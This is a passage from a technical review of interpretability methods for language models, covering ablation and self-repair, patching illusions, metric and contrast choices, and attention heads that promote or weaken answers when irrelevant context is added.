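Recoveries also don't add up. Heads 4 and 9 of layer 12 each gave 17.2 percent recovery alone, but 74.8 percent together. Their outputs must combine in later layers, because heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same residual stream. This rules out the experimenter's suggestion that one head uses the other's output. Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect in GPT-2 XL, an older open model, where patching several adjacent feed-forward blocks together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching them one by one.

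### Later components compensate

Ablation can also miss a component that produced the answer, because later components make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this *self-repair* in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. Without self-repair, we would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also disrupt later ones.

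In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.6.

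McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a null result from ablation is ambiguous. Suppose an early component contributes x to the output. A later component might always cancel this contribution, so the early component never affects the output. Or the later component might do nothing while x is present and supply x when it is missing. Ablating the early component changes nothing in either case, but in the second case the early component was responsible for the output in the normal run.

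Self-repair isn't limited to whole layers or to factual questions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it in many late-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. An ablation result therefore can't be corrected by a fixed percentage.

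More recent evidence suggests that layers adjust to each other even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average token had roughly 8 to 12 such corrections over the model's 32 layers, and numbers and dates were among the tokens with the most. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the direction of the removed contribution, especially early in the model.

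Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the compensation that follows may be a separate mechanism from the ordinary corrections. Their results show that adjustment between layers is common, but not how often it hides the cause of a wrong answer. None of these experiments used retrieved passages.

### States the model never encounters

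Conversely, an ablation may hurt or even improve performance for reasons unrelated to the component's role. For example, later layers may respond to a zeroed head in ways they never would otherwise.

Rushing and Nanda found one such side effect in the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the residual stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, with direct contribution d,

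new score = (S / S′) × (old score − d)

With an old score of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the new score is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had contributed positively to it. The ratio multiplies every candidate's score, so it can widen the margin between two answers but can't change which one is ahead, which is a good reason to measure margins.

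The choice of replacement affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one last-layer head mattered most. Zeroing the head's output reduced S on all of them, replacing it with its average reduced S on 98.75 percent, and replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text reduced S on 90.66 percent. The last method, *resample ablation*, is patching from a source chosen to be irrelevant.

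Corrupting the prompt can also produce strange internal states. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small, another early open model, should complete this sentence with "Mary". One method added random noise to the vector for the second "John". The other replaced that word with "Mary", which makes a valid sentence whose answer is "John".

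On the original sentences, a group of heads that copy names gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the word preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but adding noise split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of some earlier heads that guide the name-copying heads. Recovery was 104 percent after the replacement but only 49 percent after the noise. They read this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study, and recommend replacing words instead.

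### Patching part of a vector

Some researchers patch only one direction within a component's vector, hoping to isolate a single piece of information such as a date. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a route that the model wasn't using.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results to get the output, x. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but *dormant*, meaning that it is zero for every input. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, exactly as it would be for input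 5, although the patch didn't change the value that normally carries the signal.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to carry information about which of two names came first, and patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. Both sentences have the same right answer, so the recovery formula doesn't apply. Instead, they reported the percentage of the right name's margin that the patch removed. At 100 percent, the margin is zero.

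| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an illusion because most of the effect depends on a part of the vector that can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction doesn't have this problem. They also found illusory directions in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers.

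*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and shows that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the third hidden value carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The paper also argues that changing 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, whatever happens to the margin.

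The reply by Wu and colleagues is right that removing the disconnected part isn't a decisive test on its own. But the two papers agree that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names, which Makelov and colleagues inferred from patching the whole layer. A successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Replacing a head's entire output, as Kukreja and colleagues did, avoids this particular problem.

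### The metric and the contrasting prompt

The choice of metric alone can hide a component. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, one head was known to make the right name less likely. After they replaced the second "John", the original right answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured effect was −0.022, too small to meet their detection threshold. The head was clearly detectable with the logit margin, which has no lower bound.

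The choice of contrasting prompt matters at least as much, because patching can only detect components that respond to what differs between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the second mention of "John". They found all three with almost every variant of the method when they instead changed the two names in the first clause.

For a retrieved passage, there are three obvious contrasts.

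| Change to the railway passage | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The text of the question and the other passages | Prompt length, later token positions, and everything the passage supplied |
| Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | Also prompt length and token positions | Topic, entities and the wrong year |
| Change only "1890" to "1875" | Also topic, entities and nearly all the wording | The wrong year |

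Deleting the passage is closest to what a filter in a RAG system would do, so it is the best test of whether filtering would help. But if the answer improves, the shorter prompt may be responsible. Replacing the passage with text of equal length rules out that explanation and keeps the two prompts aligned, so a researcher can patch at any position. It still can't separate the effect of the wrong year from the effect of having another passage about a Scottish bridge.

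Changing only the year in the passage, from 1890 to 1875, separates these explanations. If the model answers "1875", it was taking its answer from this passage. If it still answers "1890", the year probably came from somewhere else, such as another passage with the same error or the model's training. If it answers "1964", then 1890 itself mattered, perhaps because the model already associated that year with the bridge.

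The metric for this contrast has to include the new year, 1875. Suppose that before the change, the wrong year, 1890, scores 5.0 and the correct year, 1964, scores 4.7. After the change, 1890 scores 2.0, 1964 still scores 4.7, and 1875 scores 5.0. The margin of 1890 over 1964 falls from 0.3 to −2.7, which seems to show that the change fully removed the distraction, but the model still gives a wrong year from the same passage.

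### Controls for each objection

| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| Later components hid the effect of an ablation | Measure their direct contributions before and after, and ablate likely backups together |
| The intervention created an unnatural state | Compare zero, average and resampled replacements, and apply the same intervention to random heads |
| The patch worked only by removing the old value | Ablate the same component in the same run |
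| The patch activated a dormant route | Patch the whole component, and test the direction on new prompts |
| The metric hid or exaggerated the effect | Report raw margins and actual answers, including answers outside the chosen pair |
| The result depends on the contrasting prompt | Use several contrasts that each change one thing, and patch in both directions |

Holding all later components at their original values during the ablation also prevents compensation, but it blocks any legitimate effect that the ablated component has through later layers. In the fruit experiment, this would miss most of head 4's effect, which must have come through later layers because the head directly added only about 0.15 to the margin on the clean prompt.

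A different clean prompt would test the copying explanation for the fruit result. If the count were "1 Grape 1 Orange 1 Peach and 1", the right answer would still be "Mango", but copying the original order would no longer produce it. If copying made layer 12 dispensable, removing the layer's attention should greatly reduce the margin on the clean prompt too.

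## Heads that promote words from the context

The copying suspected in the fruit experiment requires a repeated phrase, "Grape and". Language models also favour words from the prompt when no phrase is repeated. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this *contextual entrainment*. A token that has appeared in the prompt gets a higher logit as a possible next token, even if it is irrelevant to the question. They traced the effect to particular attention heads by switching heads off and measuring the change in the answer, without using attention maps.

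### Four types of context

Niu and colleagues built prompts from simple facts. Each prompt has a short context followed by a question and the start of its answer, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the right completion is "orange".

| Type | Example of context | Context word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
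| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The related context is a small example of a hard distractor, and the irrelevant context is an example of unrelated context. The counterfactual statement is false, but it is about bananas, so it doesn't contradict the right answer about mangoes.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a context had these average effects:

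| Type | Change in right answer's logit | Change in context word's logit | Margin of right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +0.75 | +4.08 | 7.78 → 4.45 |
| Irrelevant | −1.23 | +4.92 | 13.63 → 7.49 |
| Random | −1.17 | +4.01 | 13.50 → 8.33 |

Raising a word's logit by 4 multiplies its probability by about 55 relative to a word whose logit stays the same. The context word's logit rose in all five models that Niu and colleagues tested, and counterfactual statements raised it more than true ones did.

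Promoting a context word doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the right answer still leads by several logits on average. Errors are more likely when the context word was already a plausible answer. Niu and colleagues show that Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Asia" when the prompt begins with "Japan is in Asia". In the bridge example, where the answer is a year, the railway passage is more likely to cause an error because it promotes "1890", while the passage about bread ovens would promote words like "bread", which aren't plausible answers. An attention map doesn't show how plausible a word was before the model read the passage.

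Related context also raises the right answer's logit, which Niu and colleagues think happens because it hints at what the question means. Given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model suggests "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian it suggests "Spanish". However, for questions about languages, related and irrelevant context both raised the right answer's average probability from 0.23 to 0.56, so any plain factual sentence may be enough to signal that a fact is expected.

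The effect also depends on model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters in an older family, Cerebras-GPT, and found that the larger ones resisted false claims better but were more inclined to repeat arbitrary words. A random word gained 0.82 logits in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest, while the gain from a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", fell from 9.69 to 2.30.

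### Learning which heads to switch off

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a mask to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. The mask multiplies the head's output by 1, which leaves it unchanged, or by 0, which removes it. Testing all 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations is infeasible, so the researchers trained the masks by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Gradient descent requires quantities that can change gradually, but a mask can only be on or off. The method therefore gives each head an adjustable number l, and σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l)) is the probability of keeping the head. At each training step, the method adds random noise to l, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and rounds it to get the mask. The model runs with the rounded value, but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding, so training can still adjust l.

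Training minimises

loss = (context word's logit − right answer's logit) + λ × (average probability of switching a head off)

The first part rewards a larger margin for the right answer, and the second part discourages removing many heads. (The published formula has σ(l) in the second part, which by their definition of the mask would penalise *keeping* heads. This is presumably a slip, since they say that they want to remove few. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* uses 1 − σ(l) in its version.)

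The penalty is weak. With λ = 1 and 1,024 heads, it adds only about 0.001 logits for each head switched off, so switching off a head lowers the loss whenever it widens the margin by more than that. The first part of the loss also sets no upper limit on the margin. Once the search has undone the effect of the context, any other change that widens the margin still lowers the loss.

The loss doesn't include attention weights, so the search selects heads by their effect on the answer, not by where they attend.

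### The capital-city case

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5 percent of the total. Niu and colleagues then ran the test prompts with and without a context, and with these heads on and off.

| Heads | Context | Right answer's logit | Context word's logit | Margin | Context word's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | None | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,756.7 |
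| All on | Present | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 37.5 |
| 36 off | None | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707.3 |
| 36 off | Present | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,289.6 |

The context raised the context word's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. Because the experiment varies the context and the heads separately, this is strong causal evidence that the context promoted the word and that the promotion depended on these heads. The context also raised the right answer's logit, by 1.17 with all heads on and 1.72 with the 36 off.

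However, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the test contained almost no errors for the intervention to correct. The dataset also has only 24 capital-city facts. Depending on how Niu and colleagues divided them, the test set either covers two or three countries or reuses training countries in new combinations.

In one of their examples, the model came closer to an error. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", they asked for the capital of Nigeria. The right answer's logit was only 0.86 higher than that of "Berlin" and 2.00 higher than that of "Moscow". Switching off the heads increased these gaps to 7.54 and 7.79, and moved "Berlin" from second place to 53rd. "Berlin" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must have supplied it from what it already knew about Germany. The heads therefore affect more than the literal copying of words. An attention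 map could show weight on "Germany" or "Moscow", but not on "Berlin".

#### Other abilities

Niu and colleagues report that removing the 36 heads had little effect on other tasks, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the lower score for the context word. Average accuracy on ten MMLU subjects fell from 56.3 to 55.5 percent. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model's first choice was right in 84.8 percent of word translations, down from 85.4 percent, and accuracy on two-digit addition rose slightly.

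The results for other kinds of facts are less reassuring. Niu and colleagues emphasise whether the right answer is among the model's top three or top ten choices, because some questions have several good answers. Their top-three and top-ten figures with the heads off are identical for all fifteen kinds of fact, which looks like a copying error. The model's first choice, which is what a user normally sees, was right 56.0 percent of the time on average with the heads on and 55.0 percent with them off. But its accuracy fell from 72.0 to 54.5 percent for the countries of landmarks, and rose from 37.0 to 60.3 percent for the languages of countries.

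### Whether each relation has its own heads

The search selected between 30 and 110 heads depending on the relation, meaning the kind of fact that the prompt asks about. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the relation rather than to the model, but their own checks give reason to doubt this. When they repeated the capital-city search five times, it selected between 60 and 96 heads, far more than the original 36. Any two runs shared only 32 to 55 percent of the heads that either run selected. This overlap is well above chance, but since even the same relation produces different sets of heads, different sets don't imply different mechanisms.

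Switching off the 36 capital-city heads also increased the margin for all fourteen other relations, on average by about half as much as switching off the heads selected for each relation.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* looked for heads shared across relations. It ran separate searches on 16 relations in six models and kept the heads that at least eight of the searches selected, 2 to 4 percent of the total. It measured how much a sentence's log-probability per token as a possible response increases when the sentence appears in the prompt. Switching off the shared heads reduced this increase from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

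Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested sharing in more detail in Llama-3.1-8B, using 19 relations in four families, such as part–whole relations and categories. Each prompt puts a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only the prompts where the model preferred the right answer without the added fact and where adding the fact reduced that preference by at least 0.5 logits.

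They ran a similar mask search on each relation, on each family, and on a mixture of all 19 relations, and took the 80 top-ranked heads each time. They measured *normalised recovery*, the same fraction that researchers report for patching, but applied it to ablation.

| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 from the mixed search (the shared set) | 1.46 |
| 80 from the search on the same relation | 1.40 |
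| 80 from the search on the same family | 1.31 |
| 80 from the family search, excluding the shared set | 0.96 |
| 80 that the single-relation searches rarely selected | 0.08 |
| 80 at random | −0.09 |

Different relations appear to share many of the same heads. On average, a set found for one relation recovered 84 percent of the loss on relations from a different family and 96 percent on other relations in its own family. The shared set had an average of 33 heads in common with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi found similar overlap between shared and family sets in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

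Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Zheng and Shi emphasise that 75 of the 80 shared heads appear in at least one single-relation set. But there are 19 such sets, and if each contained 80 random heads, about 63 of the shared heads would appear in at least one. The recovery of 0.08 for rarely selected heads doesn't rule out relation-specific heads, because a head that mattered for only one relation would be selected rarely and have little effect on an average over 19 relations.

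Zheng and Shi therefore propose a shared core of heads with smaller additions for each family and relation. When they removed separate groups of heads in different combinations, the shared group contributed about 2.9 logits to the margin, the family group 1.0 and the relation group 1.2. Their proposal fits the evidence better than purely relation-specific or purely universal heads would, but recovery was 0.96 without any of the shared heads, so the core isn't the only group that can counteract the added fact.

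The prompt design may explain part of the sharing. The added fact and the question use the same wording, so a head that copies whatever followed an earlier "is" could promote the wrong answer for any relation. Random words don't provide this cue, and Zheng and Shi didn't use them to search for heads.

### What recovery above 100 percent means

A recovery of 1.46, or 146 percent, means that the right answer ended up further ahead than it had been without the added fact. It therefore can't be the share of the added fact's effect that the shared heads carried. The same happens in the capital-city case, where the margin of 13.20 exceeds the original 10.76, a recovery of 179 percent.

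In that case, most of the excess is harmless. Of the extra 2.44 logits, 1.70 come from the right answer, because related context raises its score. The other 0.74 come from the context word, which scored lower than when it wasn't in the prompt. Removing the heads lowered the context word's score by 0.88 even without a context, so these heads must do something besides promoting words from the context.

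Zheng and Shi's results suggest the same. Removing the shared set increased the margin by 4.90 logits when the prompt included the added fact, but also by 0.99 when it didn't. The difference of 3.91 is close to the average loss of 3.86 that the added fact caused. The averaging also raises the reported recovery, because the same gain is a larger fraction of a smaller loss. Recovery was highest, at 1.80, in the family of relations with the smallest average loss.

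Both teams chose the heads using loss functions that reward a wider margin without limit, so we should expect some overshoot. Testing on new prompts guards against heads that worked only by chance in training, but it doesn't show that the heads normally have the function the search was designed to remove. The loss in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* addresses this problem with a reward that levels off once the model prefers its own answer to the context sentence, and it also penalizes changes to the model's predictions when there is no context.

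Patching gives a smaller estimate. Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the prompt without the added fact, which recovered 60 percent of the loss in 100 test cases. They read this as evidence that the effect isn't an artefact of setting outputs to zero, and that seems right. The 60 percent figure is also easier to interpret than the 146 percent from ablation, because the patch restores what these heads do when nothing distracts the model. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the ablation removed the heads' outputs at every position and the patch changed them only at the answer position.

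### From promoted words to wrong answers

Reducing entrainment improves the model's answers less than the logits suggest. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, adding a true fact about something else lowered average accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 percent. Switching off the heads selected for each relation cut the promotion of the added sentence from 2.02 to 0.05 but raised accuracy only to 62.1 percent, partly because it also lowered accuracy on prompts without context to 70.7 percent. The remaining gap of 8.6 points between prompts with and without the added fact is about half the original gap, so the added fact evidently does harm in other ways too.

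Entrainment also doesn't explain why irrelevant context lowers the right answer's own logit. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja and colleagues) reports that none of the 36 capital-city heads is among the 20 heads it associates most strongly with that drop.

In the capital-city case, these experiments showed that the same context raised the right answer by 1.17 logits and a wrong one by 4.24. A single attention weight on the context can't show both effects, or which was larger. The attention maps of these heads may still be informative. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Zheng and Shi compared the heads' attention weights with their effects, so their results don't show how often the maps would be misleading.

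The prompts contain one or two short sentences and no gold passage, so applying the results to RAG requires a further inference. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use RAG datasets, but argue that an effect that occurs with random words should also occur with more structured text. This is a reasonable argument that retrieved passages will promote their words, but not that switching off the heads would help. In the bridge example, the same heads might promote both "1890" and "1964", and removing them could reduce support for the right answer as much as for the wrong one. Zheng and Shi found a possible sign of this harm in a set of tasks where the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, including arbitrary pairings with invented labels. Removing the shared heads left first-choice accuracy unchanged at 31.6 percent, but the right answer was among the top ten choices 61.0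 percent of the time, down from 66.9.

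## Heads that lose support for the right answer under unrelated context

Zheng and Shi measured the right answer's lead over the distractor, which can shrink even when the right answer's own score stays the same. Kukreja and colleagues looked at that score itself in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a preprint from November 2026. They changed attention in some experiments and head outputs in others, using the same prompts, so their results are directly relevant to what we can infer from an attention map.

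In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, while "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raises it by 4.8. That increase is well above the average across their test questions, where stating the answer raised its logit by 0.5 to 1.0.

### Restoring outputs and blocking attention

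Kukreja and colleagues intervened on all the heads in the middle third of each model's layers, only at the last position of the prompt. They either replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run on the question alone or masked the heads' attention to the unrelated text. The short texts were single sentences, and the long ones were Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Unrelated text | Change in right answer's logit | Change in its lead over the best rival | Logit change undone by patching |
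|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | −1.45 | −0.28 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long | −1.88 | −1.20 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Short | −0.71 | −0.11 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Long | −1.57 | −0.73 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short | +0.52 | +0.33 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Long | −0.48 | −0.79 | −6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Short | −0.53 | −0.53 | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Long | −1.23 | −0.90 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Short | −0.38 | −0.32 | 41% |
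| GPT-2 XL | Long | −1.72 | −1.26 | 53% |

The recovery of 41 to 90 percent comes from four of the five models. In Llama, patching restored about 0.9 logits with the short text and 1.0 with the long one, more than five times the most that masking restored in any model (0.17).

Qwen2.5-7B is an exception because the short text *raised* the right answer's logit, so the 72 percent refers to a benefit that patching removed. Patching had no clear effect with the long text.

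In Llama, the short text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but the answer's lead over its best rival shrank by only 0.28 because the rival's logit fell nearly as much. Lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so most of that loss couldn't have produced an error. With the long text, nearly two thirds of the loss reduced the lead.

The two interventions differ so much because masking only stops the middle heads from attending directly to the unrelated text from the last position. Patching inserts outputs from a run without that text, so it also undoes effects that reached these heads by other routes. The words "capital" and "Germany" come after the unrelated sentence, so their vectors can hold information from it, and so can the vector at the last position.

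Huynh and colleagues found such a route in their image experiments. Masking the distractors' connections to all the text corrected far more errors than masking only their connection to the answer position. The attention measurements suggest how the harm might arise. Images received 10 to 15 percent of the question tokens' attention however many there were, but the relevant image's share of that attention, averaged over layers, fell from 57–66 percent with one distractor to 23–39 percent with five. Masking attention from the question's words to the unrelated sentence would test whether something similar explains the gap in the text models.

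The right answer lost support under unrelated context, even though the heads that attend to answers put little attention on that context. Kukreja and colleagues selected ten middle-layer heads in each model that attend strongly to the answer when the context states it. These heads gave 0.19 to 0.27 of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence, and only about 0.01 to unrelated filler. An attention map of these heads could easily have suggested that the unrelated text was harmless.

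Patching is impractical as a repair because it requires a run without the context and doesn't distinguish harmful from helpful context. When the context stated the answer, the same patch removed 45 to 87 percent of the context's benefit in four models and 33 percent in Qwen. This is expected, since the inserted outputs come from a run without that context.

### A score for finding the heads

To find individual heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an *intrusion score*. Let a be the head's total attention from the last position to the unrelated text, and let d be its direct logit attribution for the right answer. The score is the average, over many prompts, of

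a × max(0, d without the text − d with the text)

A head that gives the text 0.5 of its attention and whose direct support for "Berlin" falls from 2.0 to 1.4 scores 0.3 on that prompt. A head that gives the text 0.9 of its attention but keeps all its support scores 0, and one that gives it 0.02 but loses 3.0 of support scores 0.06. The highest-scoring heads, called *intrusion heads*, therefore both attend to the text and lose support for the answer.

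The score doesn't show that the attention caused the loss, because the loss may come from what the head reads elsewhere. It also ignores increases in support. If a head gives the unrelated text half its attention, and its support rises by 1 on half the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half, it scores 0.25 even though its average support doesn't change.

Patching provides better evidence that these heads matter. Replacing the outputs of the top twenty heads with their outputs from the context-free run reversed 18 to 93 percent of the drop in the right answer's logit in the four models other than Qwen. Patching twenty random heads reversed at most 5 percent. Most of the intrusion heads are not the ones in the middle-layer experiment, since 17 of Llama's twenty are in the last third of the model.

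None of Llama's twenty heads are among the 36 entrainment heads. This isn't good evidence that the two groups have different functions, because twenty heads chosen at random would also include none of the 36 about half the time.

### The part from the added text and the part from the rest

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so it can be split exactly by source:

o = P + U

P is the part from the added text, and U is the part from everything else, including the question and the attention sink. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much each part directly supported the right answer and the distractor words. They used twenty intrusion heads, chosen after excluding the forty heads that did most to retrieve answers from helpful context. The table shows how these measurements changed when short unrelated text was added to the question. The scale differs between models, so the numbers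 are best compared within a row.

| Model | Right answer, from P | Right answer, from U | Distractor words, from P | Distractor words, from U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

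The part of these heads' output that comes from the added text promotes distractor words but barely lowers the right answer. Almost all the lost support for "Berlin" comes from weaker contributions from the rest of the prompt, rather than from "computers" counting against it. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the contribution from the last position drops most. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the larger drops are at the words naming the country and the relation.

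#### Displaced attention

The contributions may be weaker because of *displaced attention*. Attention weights sum to 1, so if the added text takes a share a and nothing else changes, every other weight is multiplied by 1 − a. The question's contribution shrinks in the same proportion, even if the added text contributes nothing itself. Useless text could cause an error this way, and this is probably what the engineer in the bridge example has in mind when blaming the bread ovens.

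The damage displacement can do depends on a, the share of attention that the short text receives. In the twenty heads described above, this share averaged 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Mistral, 0.14 in Pythia, 0.23 in Qwen and 0.25 in GPT-2 XL. Displacement alone would therefore reduce the other contributions by about a tenth in Llama and a quarter in GPT-2 XL. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the displaced attention came from the sink, as it did when Zhu and colleagues used focus directions to move attention towards documents.

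Displacement would also shrink all the other contributions in the same proportion, but in Llama, support from the last position fell by 0.07 while support from the country's name rose by 0.04. Unless the country's name originally reduced support for the right answer, something besides its weight must have changed.

Other studies find that added text takes attention from useful text. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports that additional background text lowered both the attention on supporting tokens and their attention rank. In the secret-code task, Liu found that competing statements reduced attention to the right statement from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. If the code's probability fell in proportion to this attention, the slope of its log-probability against log-attention would be 1. The measured slopes were 1.4 to 4.0, so the probability fell more than proportional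 displacement predicts.

It also isn't clear how much the topic of the added text matters. When Kukreja and colleagues compared unrelated text with neutral filler of the same length, much of the loss of direct support for the right answer disappeared, although some remained for the long text in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. The promotion of distractor words persisted. Much of the lost support may therefore come from having any text before the question, whatever its topic. Du and colleagues similarly found that accuracy fell when the added tokens were only whitespace.

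In the image experiments, by contrast, the content of the distractors accounted for about three quarters of the loss in accuracy. Huynh and colleagues found that five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, averaged over three models, while five real distractors lowered it by 13.3 points.

### Masking removes one part and amplifies the other

Attention masking reverses displacement, but it also removes whatever the head took from the blocked text. Suppose that a head gives the added text a total weight of a. The other weights sum to 1 − a, and after masking they must sum to 1, so the softmax divides each of them by 1 − a. If the head's inputs stay the same, its output changes from P + U to U / (1 − a), which is a change of

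−P + [a / (1 − a)] U

The first term removes the added text's contribution, and the second amplifies the rest. If the mask blocks 60 percent of the head's attention, the remaining contribution is multiplied by 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

As an invented example, suppose such a head adds 0.4 to "Berlin" and 0.1 to "computers" from the question, and 0.6 to "computers" from the added text.

| Change to the head | Support for "Berlin" | Support for "computers" |
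|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Remove P only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Amplify U only | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Mask (both) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Amplify the whole output | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Removing the added text's contribution does not itself increase support for "Berlin" here. Support rises only because masking multiplies the question's contribution to the head's output by 2.5. If that contribution favoured the wrong answer, masking would amplify support for the wrong answer by the same factor.

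The change can also be written as a(ū − p̄), where p̄ is the average content per unit of attention in the blocked text and ū is the average in the rest. Blocking text that receives 60 percent of a head's attention may therefore change the head's output very little if the remaining text supplies similar content on average. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* makes a related point about discarding tokens to save computation. When the two averages are close, deleting tokens and rescaling the remaining weights can keep the output nearer to the original than deleting them without rescaling.

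#### Separate tests of removal and amplification

Kukreja and colleagues tested the two operations separately by editing the outputs of the same twenty heads directly. These are the changes in the log-probability of the right answer with long unrelated text:

| Model | Remove P | Amplify U | Both | Amplify the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 | −0.033 |
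| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 | +0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 | −0.831 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 | −5.107 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 | −0.281 |

Most of the effects are small. The largest gain, 0.277, makes the right answer about 32 percent more likely, while the gain of 0.017 in Mistral makes it less than 2 percent more likely. Removing the added text's contribution made the right answer more likely in Pythia and GPT-2 XL but slightly less likely in the other three models.

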